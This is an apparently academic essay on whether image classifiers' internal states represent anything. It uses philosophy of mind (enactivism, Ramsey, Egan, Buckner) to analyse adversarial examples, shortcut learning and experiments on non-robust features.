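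Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, explain how this departs from tradition. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way mental states are about or directed at things, and they have mostly assumed that this amounts to representation. Hutto and Myin separate the two in their 2017 book, where they describe the most basic intentionality as a contentless attitude towards an object.

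It is doubtful whether this positive half of the theory applies to classifiers. Schlicht and Starzak stress that many enactivists attribute intentionality to whole living organisms, which express it in their behaviour, and not to states inside them. A classifier is not alive, and it does not move around or seek anything. Someone who applies radical enactivism to the panda error can therefore use the argument that covariation isn't content, but would need a separate argument that a unit in a middle layer is directed at ears.

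The theory fits the special status of the output label, since Hutto and Myin allow content where there are shared symbols, and the word "gibbon" is such a symbol.

### The job of a representation

In *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2016), William Ramsey separates the question of what a state must do to count as a representation from the question of where its content comes from. He argues that some theories usually seen as rivals answer different questions. A theory of function might therefore specify what a state would be about if it were a representation, without giving any reason to think it is one.

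In his main argument, made in the 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey requires anyone who calls a state a representation to describe it doing something that we would recognise as representing. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in an organism is a pump, but says that all it does is absorb a chemical. The claim is false, because a pump has to move material from one place to another, and this structure is more like a sponge. Tonneau (2011) reviews Ramsey's book in detail in *Metaphor and Truth*.

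An ordinary map or sign is a representation because of how someone uses it. Driftwood on a beach might happen to lie in a pattern that matches the route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Nobody inside a brain or a network reads its states in this way, so a theorist who calls those states representations has to find some other role they play that is similar enough.

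Ramsey argues that responding reliably to a condition is not enough to represent it. A climber's blood changes with altitude but does not represent altitude. A history of selection or design does not make such a response a representation. Suppose Ramsey plants a tree in his garden for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but he uses the shadow only to keep cool, so it does not represent the sun's position. Similarly, a gun's designer includes a firing pin because it reliably transmits the trigger's movement to the cartridge, but the pin represents nothing.

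A unit that responds to fur looks like another relay of this kind. Fur-like patterns in the image raise its activation, which raises the score for "cat", and training set the weights this way because doing so reduced the loss. Each of these facts has a counterpart in the firing pin. Schlicht and Starzak quote the philosopher Anthony Chemero's related remark that describing such a system in terms of representation doesn't let us predict anything about its behaviour that we couldn't already predict from its dynamics. Shea answers that content explains how a system reaches one result by many routes, which a firing pin does not do.

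Ramsey also rejects the idea that a network "tacitly" represents a category because its outputs respect the category's boundaries. By that standard, a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit hard. He does count a rat's inner map of a maze as a real representation, because the parts of the map stand in the same relations as the parts of the maze and the rat uses the map in place of the maze to find its way. Tonneau thinks Ramsey's own reasoning should have led him to doubt these inner maps too.

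It is less clear what Ramsey's standard implies for a classifier's activation space, where similar animals often produce nearby points. The space is a little like a map, and the later layers respond to where a point lies in it, but the classifier does not plan a route through the space or use one part of it to find out about another. Baker and colleagues mention that imagining and planning concern absent things and are hard to explain without representation, whereas behaviour that depends only on what the senses currently register can at least potentially be explained by causes alone. Labelling a picture is behaviour of the second kind, since everything the network responds to is in the pixels it has just received.

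### Habits instead of symbols

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) apply a non-representational framework to deep learning. They argue against cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of rule-governed operations on symbols that stand for things in an external world. Engineers decide what each symbol in a symbol-processing machine stands for. In a neural network, people assign meanings only to the inputs and outputs, and training sets everything in between. Beckmann and colleagues argue that researchers who find symbols in the middle layers are relying on a philosophical picture that the engineering gives them little reason to adopt.

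One objection is that embeddings, the activations an image produces near the end of a network, seem to be representations that work. Engineers often feed them into another system, which can then do a different task. Beckmann and colleagues reply that an embedding corresponds to one particular image, not to a general property such as having fur, and that nobody can recover the image perfectly from it. The engineer chooses to treat it as standing for the image. The method's success shows that the activations contain material relevant to several tasks, but not that this material divides into symbols.

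Beckmann and colleagues draw their alternative from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, and especially from Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He described how a blind man who is used to his cane perceives objects with it, without first working out the cane's position and then inferring the shape of what it touches. Merleau-Ponty thought that past experience settles into habits like this, much as sediment settles in water, rather than surviving as a store of separate records. Beckmann and colleagues compare training to this process because each photograph shifts the weights slightly and the network keeps no copy of it.

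Beckmann and colleagues use the comparison to explain a type of error. Merleau-Ponty observed that a face seen upside down for some time comes to look monstrous, because we have no practice in dealing with faces that way up. A network trained only on upright faces would also fail on upside-down ones. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that if the network had translated each face into symbols for its parts and their arrangement, it could simply have reversed the rotation. One would expect the failure from a habit formed by training on upright faces alone.

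This is a good explanation of why the network fails, but it counts against only one kind of content. Shea's theory, for example, does not require symbols, a state for each property, or rules for combining them. A network could fail on upside-down faces because its states have contents that depend on orientation. Beckmann and colleagues also grant that some units respond to recognisable patterns, but say that these may represent something only for the scientist who interprets them. The difficulty of decomposing a network into symbols does not establish that claim, which needs an argument like Ramsey's or Hutto and Myin's.

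*Debt-free intelligence*, by Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, reaches a similar position from Daniel Dennett's complaint that theorists take out "loans of intelligence". A theorist who calls a brain event a message assumes that something in the brain can read it, and must then explain the reader. The paper discusses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Davies-Barton and colleagues prefer to say that an autoencoder becomes attuned to structure already present in its input, rather than that it invents a code and learns to read it. On their description, there is no code and therefore no reader to explain.

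### A confident error from two weights

A small example shows how much an explanation without content can do. Suppose that a classifier has only two labels, "cat" and "elephant", and computes one score from two cues:

score = 1 × shape + 5 × texture

Each cue is a number that the classifier computes from the pixels. It is +1 if the shape or texture is like a cat's, −1 if it is like an elephant's, and 0 if there is nothing to measure. The score is the "cat" logit minus the "elephant" logit. With two classes, the softmax converts the score into a probability of "cat" equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

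| Picture | Shape | Texture | Score | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | +1 | +1 | 6 | cat, 99.8% |
| Ordinary elephant | −1 | −1 | −6 | elephant, 99.8% |
| Cat shape with elephant texture | +1 | −1 | −4 | elephant, 98.2% |
| Cat outline with no texture | +1 | 0 | 1 | cat, 73.1% |
| Patch of elephant texture with no outline | 0 | −1 | −5 | elephant, 99.3% |

In the training photographs, anything shaped like a cat also had a cat's texture. The picture of a cat with elephant skin breaks this correlation, and because texture has five times the weight of shape, the score falls from 6 to −4. The weights explain the wrong label, and the size of the score explains the 98.2% confidence. The same two weights also predict the scores for an outline or a patch of skin on its own.

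Both cues also have the right values for this picture, since the shape is a cat's and the texture is an elephant's. As with the network that relied on snow, the texture value is a misrepresentation only if it represents the animal, as it would on Shea's theory, rather than the texture.

Correlation in the training data doesn't explain the weights by itself. On photographs where the cues always agree, weights of 1 and 5 give the same scores as weights of 3 and 3, or 5 and 1, so the loss is the same for all three. On the cat with elephant skin, however, equal weights give a score of 0, which is 50% for each label, while weights of 5 and 1 give 98.2% for "cat".

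A full explanation must therefore include how the network learns. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of the signal it multiplies. If both weights start at zero and the texture signal is about 2.24 times as strong as the shape signal, the texture weight will grow to about 2.24 times the shape weight. Each signal's contribution to the score is its strength times its weight, so texture will contribute about five times as much as shape (2.24 × 2.24). This explanation of texture's greater influence does not refer to content.

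Real networks compute far more than two cues, and the cues interact, so experiments with real cue-conflict images are harder to interpret. The example shows that confident error without misrepresentation is easy to produce, but not that actual errors arise this way.

### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers developed their own version of this explanation, mostly without reference to the philosophy. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual tests, where new pictures resemble the training pictures, but fails under more challenging conditions.

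"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its performance fell to the level of random guessing on pictures where location no longer went with shape. It had learned to classify the drawings by location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller.

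The paper collects similar failures from real systems of the time. One network detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but performed surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Other networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Standard networks also labelled an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned to detect certain patterns, perhaps strings or a curved outline, rather than guitars.

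Proponents of this view hold that when a network makes these confident errors, it has learned a rule and applied it to new pictures, but the rule is not the one people intended. They therefore do not describe the errors as failures to learn or to generalise. They attribute them to the training data, which contained a feature that predicted the label, and to the learning process, which favoured that feature over others. The usual loss for classifiers contributes to this because it provides little training signal once the network has found a simple feature that predicts the labels.

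Adapting the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals, Geirhos and colleagues also propose that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its performance well enough. For example, rats once appeared to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues do not present this rule as a reason to avoid talk of content. They write about a network's "image representations" in the ordinary technical sense and allow that networks may acquire high-level abilities. They contrast intended rules with unintended ones, and a state with content could take part in either. On Shea's theory, even a simple machine that rolls towards a charger has states with content, so having content need not be a high-level ability. Shortcut learning is the best evidence for the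 non-representational explanation, but it is compatible with several philosophical views.

### Whether "texture" is already a content term

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), any explanation of a network in terms of its features is already representational, because interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean an internal state whose function is to encode something. If so, the two-cue explanation attributes content to the network by using the words "shape" and "texture".

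Someone who denies that the features have content can reply by renaming the cues *s* and *t* and defining each by the calculation that produces it from the pixels. The scores, the labels, the confidence and the explanation of why the weights are unequal all stay the same. On this view, "texture" was only a convenient name for a property of the picture, and wallpaper printed with elephant skin would give the same value of *t* as an elephant.

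*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses "statistical encoding" for states that capture regularities in data, such as the activations of a network's hidden layers. It distinguishes these from states whose use depends on what they stand for. The two-cue classifier needs only a statistical encoding, since the final sum depends on the value of *t* and would be the same whatever *t* stood for.

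The reply is convincing for the toy example, where we know the formula for each cue. In a real network, researchers usually identify a cue by looking at the pictures that activate a unit and naming what they share. If they call a unit a fur detector and then treat its response to a carpet as a mistake, they are attributing content to it. Someone who rejects content has to say instead that the unit tracks a pattern shared by fur and some carpets, and should be able to specify that pattern.

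### Different images, the same error

Images of a cat, a teapot and an armchair, each covered in elephant skin, would have very different pixels, but the two-cue classifier would label them all "elephant". A defender of content can say that these errors are alike because the network represents each object as an elephant.

But the tracking explanation also identifies what the three pictures share. In each, *t* is −1, and *t* has a large weight. The explanation also covers untested pictures, and it is more detailed than "the network represents an elephant" because it predicts that changing the texture would correct the error and changing the outline would not.

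*Causal abstraction* is a way to make such general explanations precise. Researchers write down a simple model with a few variables and check whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that, at least in some cases, a state's role as a variable in such a model captures its content well. Defenders of content can welcome this as an account of what content is, while opponents can reply, much as Egan does to Shea, that "content" is then only another name for that role.

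The tracking explanation is harder to defend when nobody can say what the images share. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks confidently label an enormous set of images "guitar", and that to people some of these look like white noise and others like aeroplanes, cats or food. Saying that they all contain the feature that makes the network answer "guitar" explains nothing. Before researchers can claim that a feature explains the error, they must find one that they can measure without consulting the label. The representational explanation, that the network represents all these images as guitars, has the same problem unless there is some evidence for it other than the label.

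### What makes it an error

If the network only responds to features, it is unclear what has gone wrong when it labels a panda "gibbon". Roberts raises this difficulty against radical enactivism. If perception has no accuracy conditions, it is hard to say how an illusion differs from seeing things as they are, and it seems to follow that animals without concepts can't have illusions.

A simple reply for classifiers is that the label is wrong by the standard of the people who built and use the network. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". That standard is enough to measure a network's accuracy or to decide that it should be better.

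However, a label can be wrong for different reasons, and it is useful to tell them apart. Suppose a hardware fault reverses the sign of the texture value on its way to the sum. An ordinary cat then gets 1 − 5 = −4, and the classifier labels it "elephant" with 98.2% confidence, as it did the cat with elephant skin. Someone who accepts content can say that the texture value is false in the faulty classifier and true in the working one, but if only the label can be wrong, the two cases look the same.

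An account based on tracking can also distinguish the fault from the elephant-skin picture, because only the fault breaks the usual correlation between the texture value and the texture. But the account must explain what makes that correlation the usual one. If the fault had been there since before training, the network would have learned a texture weight of −5 instead of 5, and the reversed sign would have done no harm. A reversed value is therefore a fault only relative to the arrangement that training produced, and anyone who says so has accepted that training sets a standard that a state can fail to meet.

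Hutto and Myin accept that states of living things can fail at what evolution selected them to do. An opponent of content can likewise accept that a classifier's reversed texture value fails at its function, without calling the value false. A heart that stops also fails at its function, but it is not false of anything. To show that the classifier misrepresents, a defender of content has to show that the texture value is inaccurate, as a map can be, and not merely malfunctioning.

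## Middle views on what the network's states are about

A network learns from pixels and labels, and its states need not match people's vocabulary. Yet defenders and opponents of representational content both tend to ask whether a state is about something people have words for, such as a gibbon, an ear or a patch of fur. A state might instead correctly represent a property of the picture that nobody has named. It might be about how the picture looks rather than about the animal in it. Or it might have content only in researchers' descriptions of it.

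### True of a feature that has no name

Researchers at first suspected that adversarial examples exploit noise, meaning accidental quirks of the training photographs that a network has memorised. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that noise can't fully explain them. An image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training sets, and they often give it the same wrong label. This would be unlikely if each network had memorised its own quirks. Experiments from 2019 also suggested that adversarial alterations change features that help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

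Such features are non-robust, meaning they predict the label on ordinary data but a small change to the input can reverse them. Buckner mentions one way this could happen, which the researcher Gabriel Goh calls a containment. Suppose a network adds two quantities. One is reliable, at +1 for gibbons and −1 for pandas. The other is useless because it stays near 0 in ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can push it to 3. The sum predicts the label well on ordinary photographs, but for an altered panda it is −1 + 3 = 2, which is higher than for any ordinary gibbon.

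Buckner also describes non-robust features as ones that people can't recognise, perhaps because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because the features are spread across the whole image. He uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to ask whether it is reasonable to rely on them. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t*, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds will be blue after *t*. Mentioning a time in its definition doesn't disqualify "grue", because "green" can be defined that way too. If "bleen" means blue before *t* or green after it, then "green" means grue before *t* and bleen afterwards.

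Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution made us notice the properties that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the properties we notice, but no reason to think that others are useless for prediction. Some birds see real colour contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A network might likewise detect real features that people can't perceive.

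To take Buckner's comparison further, suppose that a feature G, invisible to people, is present in nearly every training photograph of a gibbon and in almost none of a panda. "Is a gibbon" and "has G" then fit the training data about equally well, as "green" and "grue" fit the emeralds. The altered panda has G but isn't a gibbon. A state with the content "G is present" would be true of that picture, and only the label would be false. The network would give that label because the last layer's weights link G to the word "gibbon".

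Buckner asks whether science should rely on such features. He doesn't address what fixes the content of a network's states, so the claim that the state is true extends his argument. He does say that there is usually no "ground truth" about what adversarial images depict, since their only purpose is to make people and networks disagree. That is plausible for patterns that a computer generated from scratch, but the altered panda began as a photograph, and changing its pixels by an invisible amount doesn't change which animal was photographed.

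The extension also faces the disjunction problem if G is just whatever activates the state, because the state could then never be wrong. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure G in a picture without using the state. Even then, someone who denies that the state has content could say that it merely tracks G.

This account of the panda error would fail if the features that adversarial alterations change did not help predict the labels of new photographs. It would also be less plausible if networks with different designs relied on unrelated features, because G would then depend more on how each network works than on the photographs.

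### Features that come from the network itself

Buckner thinks researchers have overlooked artefacts, a possibility between real patterns and noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about the light's position and brightness, but there was no glowing disc in front of the camera. Someone who knows how lenses work can use the flare as evidence, but others may misread the scene.

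Another of his examples comes from mathematics. One can approximate a signal that jumps from one value to another by adding many smooth waves. Near the jump, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. The overshoot therefore marks the location of the jump very accurately, but gives a false value for the signal there.

Buckner thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the last layers of a deep network contain useful artefacts of this kind. If one of them produces the label "gibbon", the network's state depends on how it processes the picture as well as on what is in the picture, so the network isn't simply right about an unnamed property of the picture. On ordinary photographs the state could be good evidence of a gibbon, as a flare is good evidence of a lamp, and altering the panda would be like painting a flare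 onto a photograph. Applying this to the panda again goes beyond what Buckner argues, and it leaves open whether the state has content.

What counts as an artefact also depends on people's purposes. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so Buckner doesn't count them as artefacts. To identify a network's artefacts, Buckner proposes classifying its features, tracing each type to the design choices that produce it, and checking whether very different networks find the same features. Agreement between networks is some evidence of a real pattern. But networks with similar components could share an artefact, and until researchers know which components produce which features, they won't know which components to vary when comparing networks.

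He also suggests intervening on a feature to see what else changes. On sunny days, one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but taking medicine to prevent it would not have changed the forest. This test suits sciences in which researchers want to control what they study. It is less helpful with photographs, because editing either G or the fur out of a picture leaves the animal unchanged.

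### About appearances and not animals

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) argues that convolutional networks represent only similarities, not objects. His argument begins with an old theory of how people form general ideas. Someone who sees a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle can attend to what the two red things have in common, ignore their shapes, and form the idea of red. She can form the idea of a triangle in the same way, from what the two triangles have in common.

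Buckner argued in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that convolutional networks learn categories in a similar way. They convert an image, step by step, into forms that depend less and less on irrelevant differences such as position. One of these steps is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. If a detector for vertical edges gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 at four neighbouring positions, max-pooling passes on 0.9, and would do the same if the edge were at any of the other three.

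Lopes accepts this description of the networks and applies to them an objection that Edmund Husserl raised against the old theory. A red triangle is like a red square in color and like a green triangle in shape. To group things by likeness, one must already be able to pick out the respect in which they are alike. If a network can do this only by comparing the likeness with earlier likenesses, it must also pick out the respect in which those are alike, and so on without end. Lopes concludes that extra layers produce only similarities of similarities, which he calls similarity amalgams, and never the concept of a kind.

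Lopes borrows Quine's term "half-entity" for what such a state is about. To represent a whole object, a system must be able to treat it as one thing and distinguish it from another just like it. He cites an example by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network recognises pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter very accurately but has no concept of him as an individual human being. The network has only learned a category of similar pictures.

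Lopes doesn't discuss adversarial examples, but on his view the state behind the label "gibbon" would mean something like "gibbon-like". Whether that is true of the altered panda depends on how one measures likeness. If likeness is distance in the network's activation space, the picture may well be close to photographs of gibbons, but then the state is true of anything that lands near those photographs, so it can't be wrong. If likeness is how the picture looks to people, it looks exactly like a panda, and the state misrepresents its appearance. A state about appearances therefore still needs a standard of error, just as a state about animals does.

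Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could often guess the labels networks gave to adversarial images. Buckner reports that they made a related suggestion, that networks can't separate what something looks like from what it really is. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, illustrates the distinction with a plush toy, which may look like a tiger without appearing to be one. The suggestion could explain why networks label an abstract pattern "guitar", if people can see something guitar-like in it. It doesn't explain the panda error, because the altered panda doesn't look like a gibbon to people.

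Lopes's regress is a problem for a network only if the network has to determine in what respect two pictures are alike. A trained network doesn't have to, because its weights already fix the respect. The two-cue classifier treats a cat, a teapot and an armchair covered in elephant skin as alike because one formula gives −1 for all three. Lopes could answer that a shared number isn't a concept, because a concept must be able to take part in reasoning such as "no gibbon is a panda". But misrepresentation may not require a capacity for reasoning. On Shea's theory, the register in the charging machine can be wrong about the machine's position even though it can't reason. Buckner had also explicitly set aside concepts with objective standards of correctness and written only about "subjective category representations".

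Lopes proposes adding a second system to the network, a "language of thought" made of separate symbols that can combine logically. Statistical learning would activate the symbol for a kind once it had come close enough. In such a hybrid, an altered image of a panda might activate the symbol for gibbon, which would be misrepresentation in the full sense.

Evidence that a network distinguishes things from their appearances would count against the view that its states are only about appearances. A classifier that receives one still picture at a time gives little opportunity to look for such evidence, but a model that follows objects through a video gives more. If the video model tracked a ball as the same ball after someone repainted it, and tracked an identical-looking ball as a different one, similarity of appearance would not be enough to describe what its states are about.

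### Content as a gloss

Egan's complaint that "represents" is only shorthand is part of a wider theory. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, begins with a physical system that adds. Researchers describe this system by pairing its states with numbers. For example, when it is in the states paired with 7 and 9, it moves into the state paired with 16. Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical content.

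This description doesn't explain why computing the function is useful. One mechanism in early vision takes in light intensities and computes how quickly they change across the image. This helps an animal find the edges of objects because, in its normal surroundings, light tends to change sharply at edges. Egan calls such facts the ecological component of the theory, and argues that these facts, the function, and the way the brain carries it out together explain the animal's success. Saying that a state represents an edge adds a gloss, an informal description that serves the researchers' purposes, such as sorting what the system does into accurate runs and mistakes.

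On this view, GoogLeNet did its arithmetic correctly when it labelled the altered picture of a panda "gibbon". Its weights define a function from pixels to probabilities, and 99.3% for "gibbon" is that function's value for that picture. The function's values correlate with the animals in ordinary photographs, but the alteration broke this correlation. Calling the result a misrepresentation usefully marks it as a mistake but states no further fact about the network.

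Different purposes may call for different glosses. Egan says a theorist might interpret the frog's state as meaning "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how it catches prey. Similarly, a developer counting mistakes could say the network represented a gibbon, and an engineer looking for the cause could say it registered the added pattern, without the two disagreeing about the network.

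### Errors that different networks share

Facchin argues that explaining adversarial errors requires ordinary content, about things in the world, as well as mathematical content. He holds that mathematical contents explain failures only if the two vary together systematically. If the brain computes too long a vector for reaching a cup, the hand overshoots, and a longer vector produces a bigger overshoot. But an altered picture that fools one network is likely to fool another in the same way, even if the two have different weights and numbers of layers, and therefore different mathematical contents.

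Facchin adds that adversarial examples surprised researchers who already knew what function a classifier computes. They then proposed explanations in terms of features and what people find similar, and he takes these explanations to involve content about the world. He doesn't think this content is a temporary aid to discovering the function, because engineers chose the function themselves.

The surprise shows only that nobody had worked out what the function would output for slightly altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues found the altered panda by calculation, so the mathematics was enough to find the mistake. The similarity people see between the original and altered pictures explains why they don't notice the alteration and why the label surprises them, and this explanation doesn't require the network's states to have content.

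Egan can also reply to the argument from shared errors, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. A network that doubles a number and then triples it has different weights in each layer from one that triples and then doubles, but both multiply by 6, so an input that misleads one will mislead the other. Facchin himself says that Egan's explanations characterise only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, so she can look to that relation for what the networks share.

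She would still need to explain why separately trained networks compute similar functions even on altered pictures. The ecological component might explain this if the networks learned correlations that are common in ordinary photographs. Facchin objects that changing the training set doesn't seem to stop errors from transferring. But two collections of photographs can contain the same correlations without sharing any pictures. This reply would fail if errors still transferred between networks whose training photographs did not share the relevant correlations, and nothing in the networks' design explained the transfer.

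Facchin raises a different objection, which is harder to answer. Miscalculating the square root of 75 doesn't explain why someone failed to grasp a cup unless the 75 stands for something relevant, such as an estimate of depth. Egan can reply that the number's correlation with depth connects the miscalculation to the failed grasp, but proponents of tracking accounts say this too.

Mathematical content doesn't clearly separate Egan from that account either. Facchin describes a device with two inputs that outputs "@" if both inputs are "@", and "#" otherwise. If "@" means true, the device computes "and", but if "@" means false, it computes "or". Nothing in the device determines which of these it computes. Egan now says that there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector, and that all attributions of content have a practical rationale. This greatly weakens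 Facchin's example. But Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reasonably wonders whether a mere mapping between states and numbers deserves to be called content.

Orlandi also thinks Egan gives up too quickly on content about the world. Our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Some attributions are better than others because of how and where the mechanism works. Someone unsure whether a unit in a classifier represents fur or a fur-like pattern can still rule out traffic lights. Egan can agree that the correlations rule out some glosses, but on her view the choice among the rest must depend on the researcher's purpose.

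In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies question whether researchers can find the vehicles without assigning content. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with what they take the content to be, then revise their ideas about the signal and the content together. For instance, they may begin with single cells and end up with a whole population. Researchers can read every activation in a classifier, but they still have to decide whether the vehicle is a unit, a group of units or a direction in activation space, and they often decide by asking what each candidate seems to be about. When a reader raised a similar worry, Egan replied that theorists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but that their explanation need not mention content.

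No wrong label could refute Egan's view by itself, since the function always accounts for the output. Evidence against it would have to come from comparing explanations. Suppose researchers could predict which new alterations would fool many different networks by treating a state as meaning "gibbon", but repeatedly failed when they used only functions and correlations. It would then be hard to call the content a gloss. Her view would also be weakened if researchers with very different purposes kept assigning the same content to the same state.

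## Whether adversarial perturbations are made of predictive features

An adversarial perturbation is the pattern of pixel changes that turns an ordinary picture into an adversarial example. The pattern added to the panda looks like static to a person, but it may contain features common in photographs of gibbons and rare in photographs of pandas. If so, the network responded to real but misleading evidence, and the error comes from the photographs it was trained on. If the pattern has nothing to do with gibbons, the error comes from some peculiarity of the network.

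Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations are made of predictive features and tested this with two experiments. Other researchers have since reproduced the main results but have also built adversarial examples that the explanation doesn't fit.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

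E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

Here E stands for the average over all the pictures in the task. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives when someone changes every picture in the most damaging way that a fixed limit allows. If δ is the change, the condition is:

E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

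Suppose pictures are labelled +1 for "gibbon" and −1 for "panda", with equally many of each. Feature A depends on the animal's outline, takes the value +1 or −1, and matches the label on 90% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted change can shift A by only 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.7. Feature B depends on a faint pattern spread over the whole picture and matches the label on 95% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9. But the same permitted change can shift B by 2, which reduces its usefulness under attack to −1.1. B therefore predicts the label better than A on ordinary pictures, but under attack it favours the wrong label on average.

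Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it favours B. Adversarial training removes B's advantage. Researchers alter the pictures during training to raise the network's loss as much as the limit allows, and the network learns from the altered versions.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in the simplest case, weighted sums of pixel values. He broke pictures of trucks and frogs down into their main patterns of variation and found none that was both useful and easy to reverse. But he could build one by adding together many patterns that were each fragile and nearly useless. A non-robust feature may therefore be the sum of many faint correlations rather than a single hidden mark, which would help to explain why people don't notice it.

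### Training on what a robust network responds to

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out the fragile features of photographs, since nobody can list those features and delete them directly. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes.

For each training photograph, they picked a different photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's activations, in the layer just before the output, were close to those for the original. They gave the new picture the original's label. Whatever the robust network responds to should therefore still go with the label. Everything else in the picture comes from the random starting photograph, so it should not help a network predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

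They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures and tested them on the original test photographs, without attacks and with attacks of two sizes. The larger attack would change each pixel value by about 2 steps out of 255 if spread evenly, and the smaller attack is half that size.

| Training | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
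| Ordinary photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row had ordinary training, yet it withstood the smaller attack on nearly half of the test photographs. Only the set of training pictures had changed, so vulnerability depends at least partly on the features in those pictures.

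The filter removed fragile features less completely than its design suggests. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that limit the change to any single pixel value. With a limit of 3 steps out of 255, the network trained on rebuilt pictures was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. With a limit of 8 steps, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. They then used the weaker network as a filter, and the pictures it produced looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one. They conclude that fragile features had survived in the rebuilt pictures and that the network trained on them had learned those features again.

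### Training on the wrong labels

The second experiment tests the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, picked a wrong class, and adjusted the pixels in small steps until an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class. They limited the total change to the size of the larger attack above. They then labelled the altered photograph with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting collection just looks mislabelled.

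In one version they picked the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They trained new networks on these collections and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

A new network trained on random wrong classes correctly classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, and one trained on shifted classes correctly classified 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. The shifted result is more striking because every training picture labeled "deer" showed a cat. A network that had learned from what people can see in those pictures would call ordinary cats "deer" and get almost nothing right. To label ordinary deer correctly, the network must have learned from something in the perturbations that ordinary photographs of deer also contain.

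Ilyas and colleagues got higher scores, 87.9% and 64.4%, on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". These scores are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in this version. Unless the test set was rebalanced, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%.

The experiment also suggests why an image that fools one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the shifted collection, which they had made using ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. This is expected if networks share errors because they pick up the same fragile features from the photographs. The result also supports the reply to Facchin that shared correlations, rather than shared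 content, could explain shared errors.

### Other ways to get the same result

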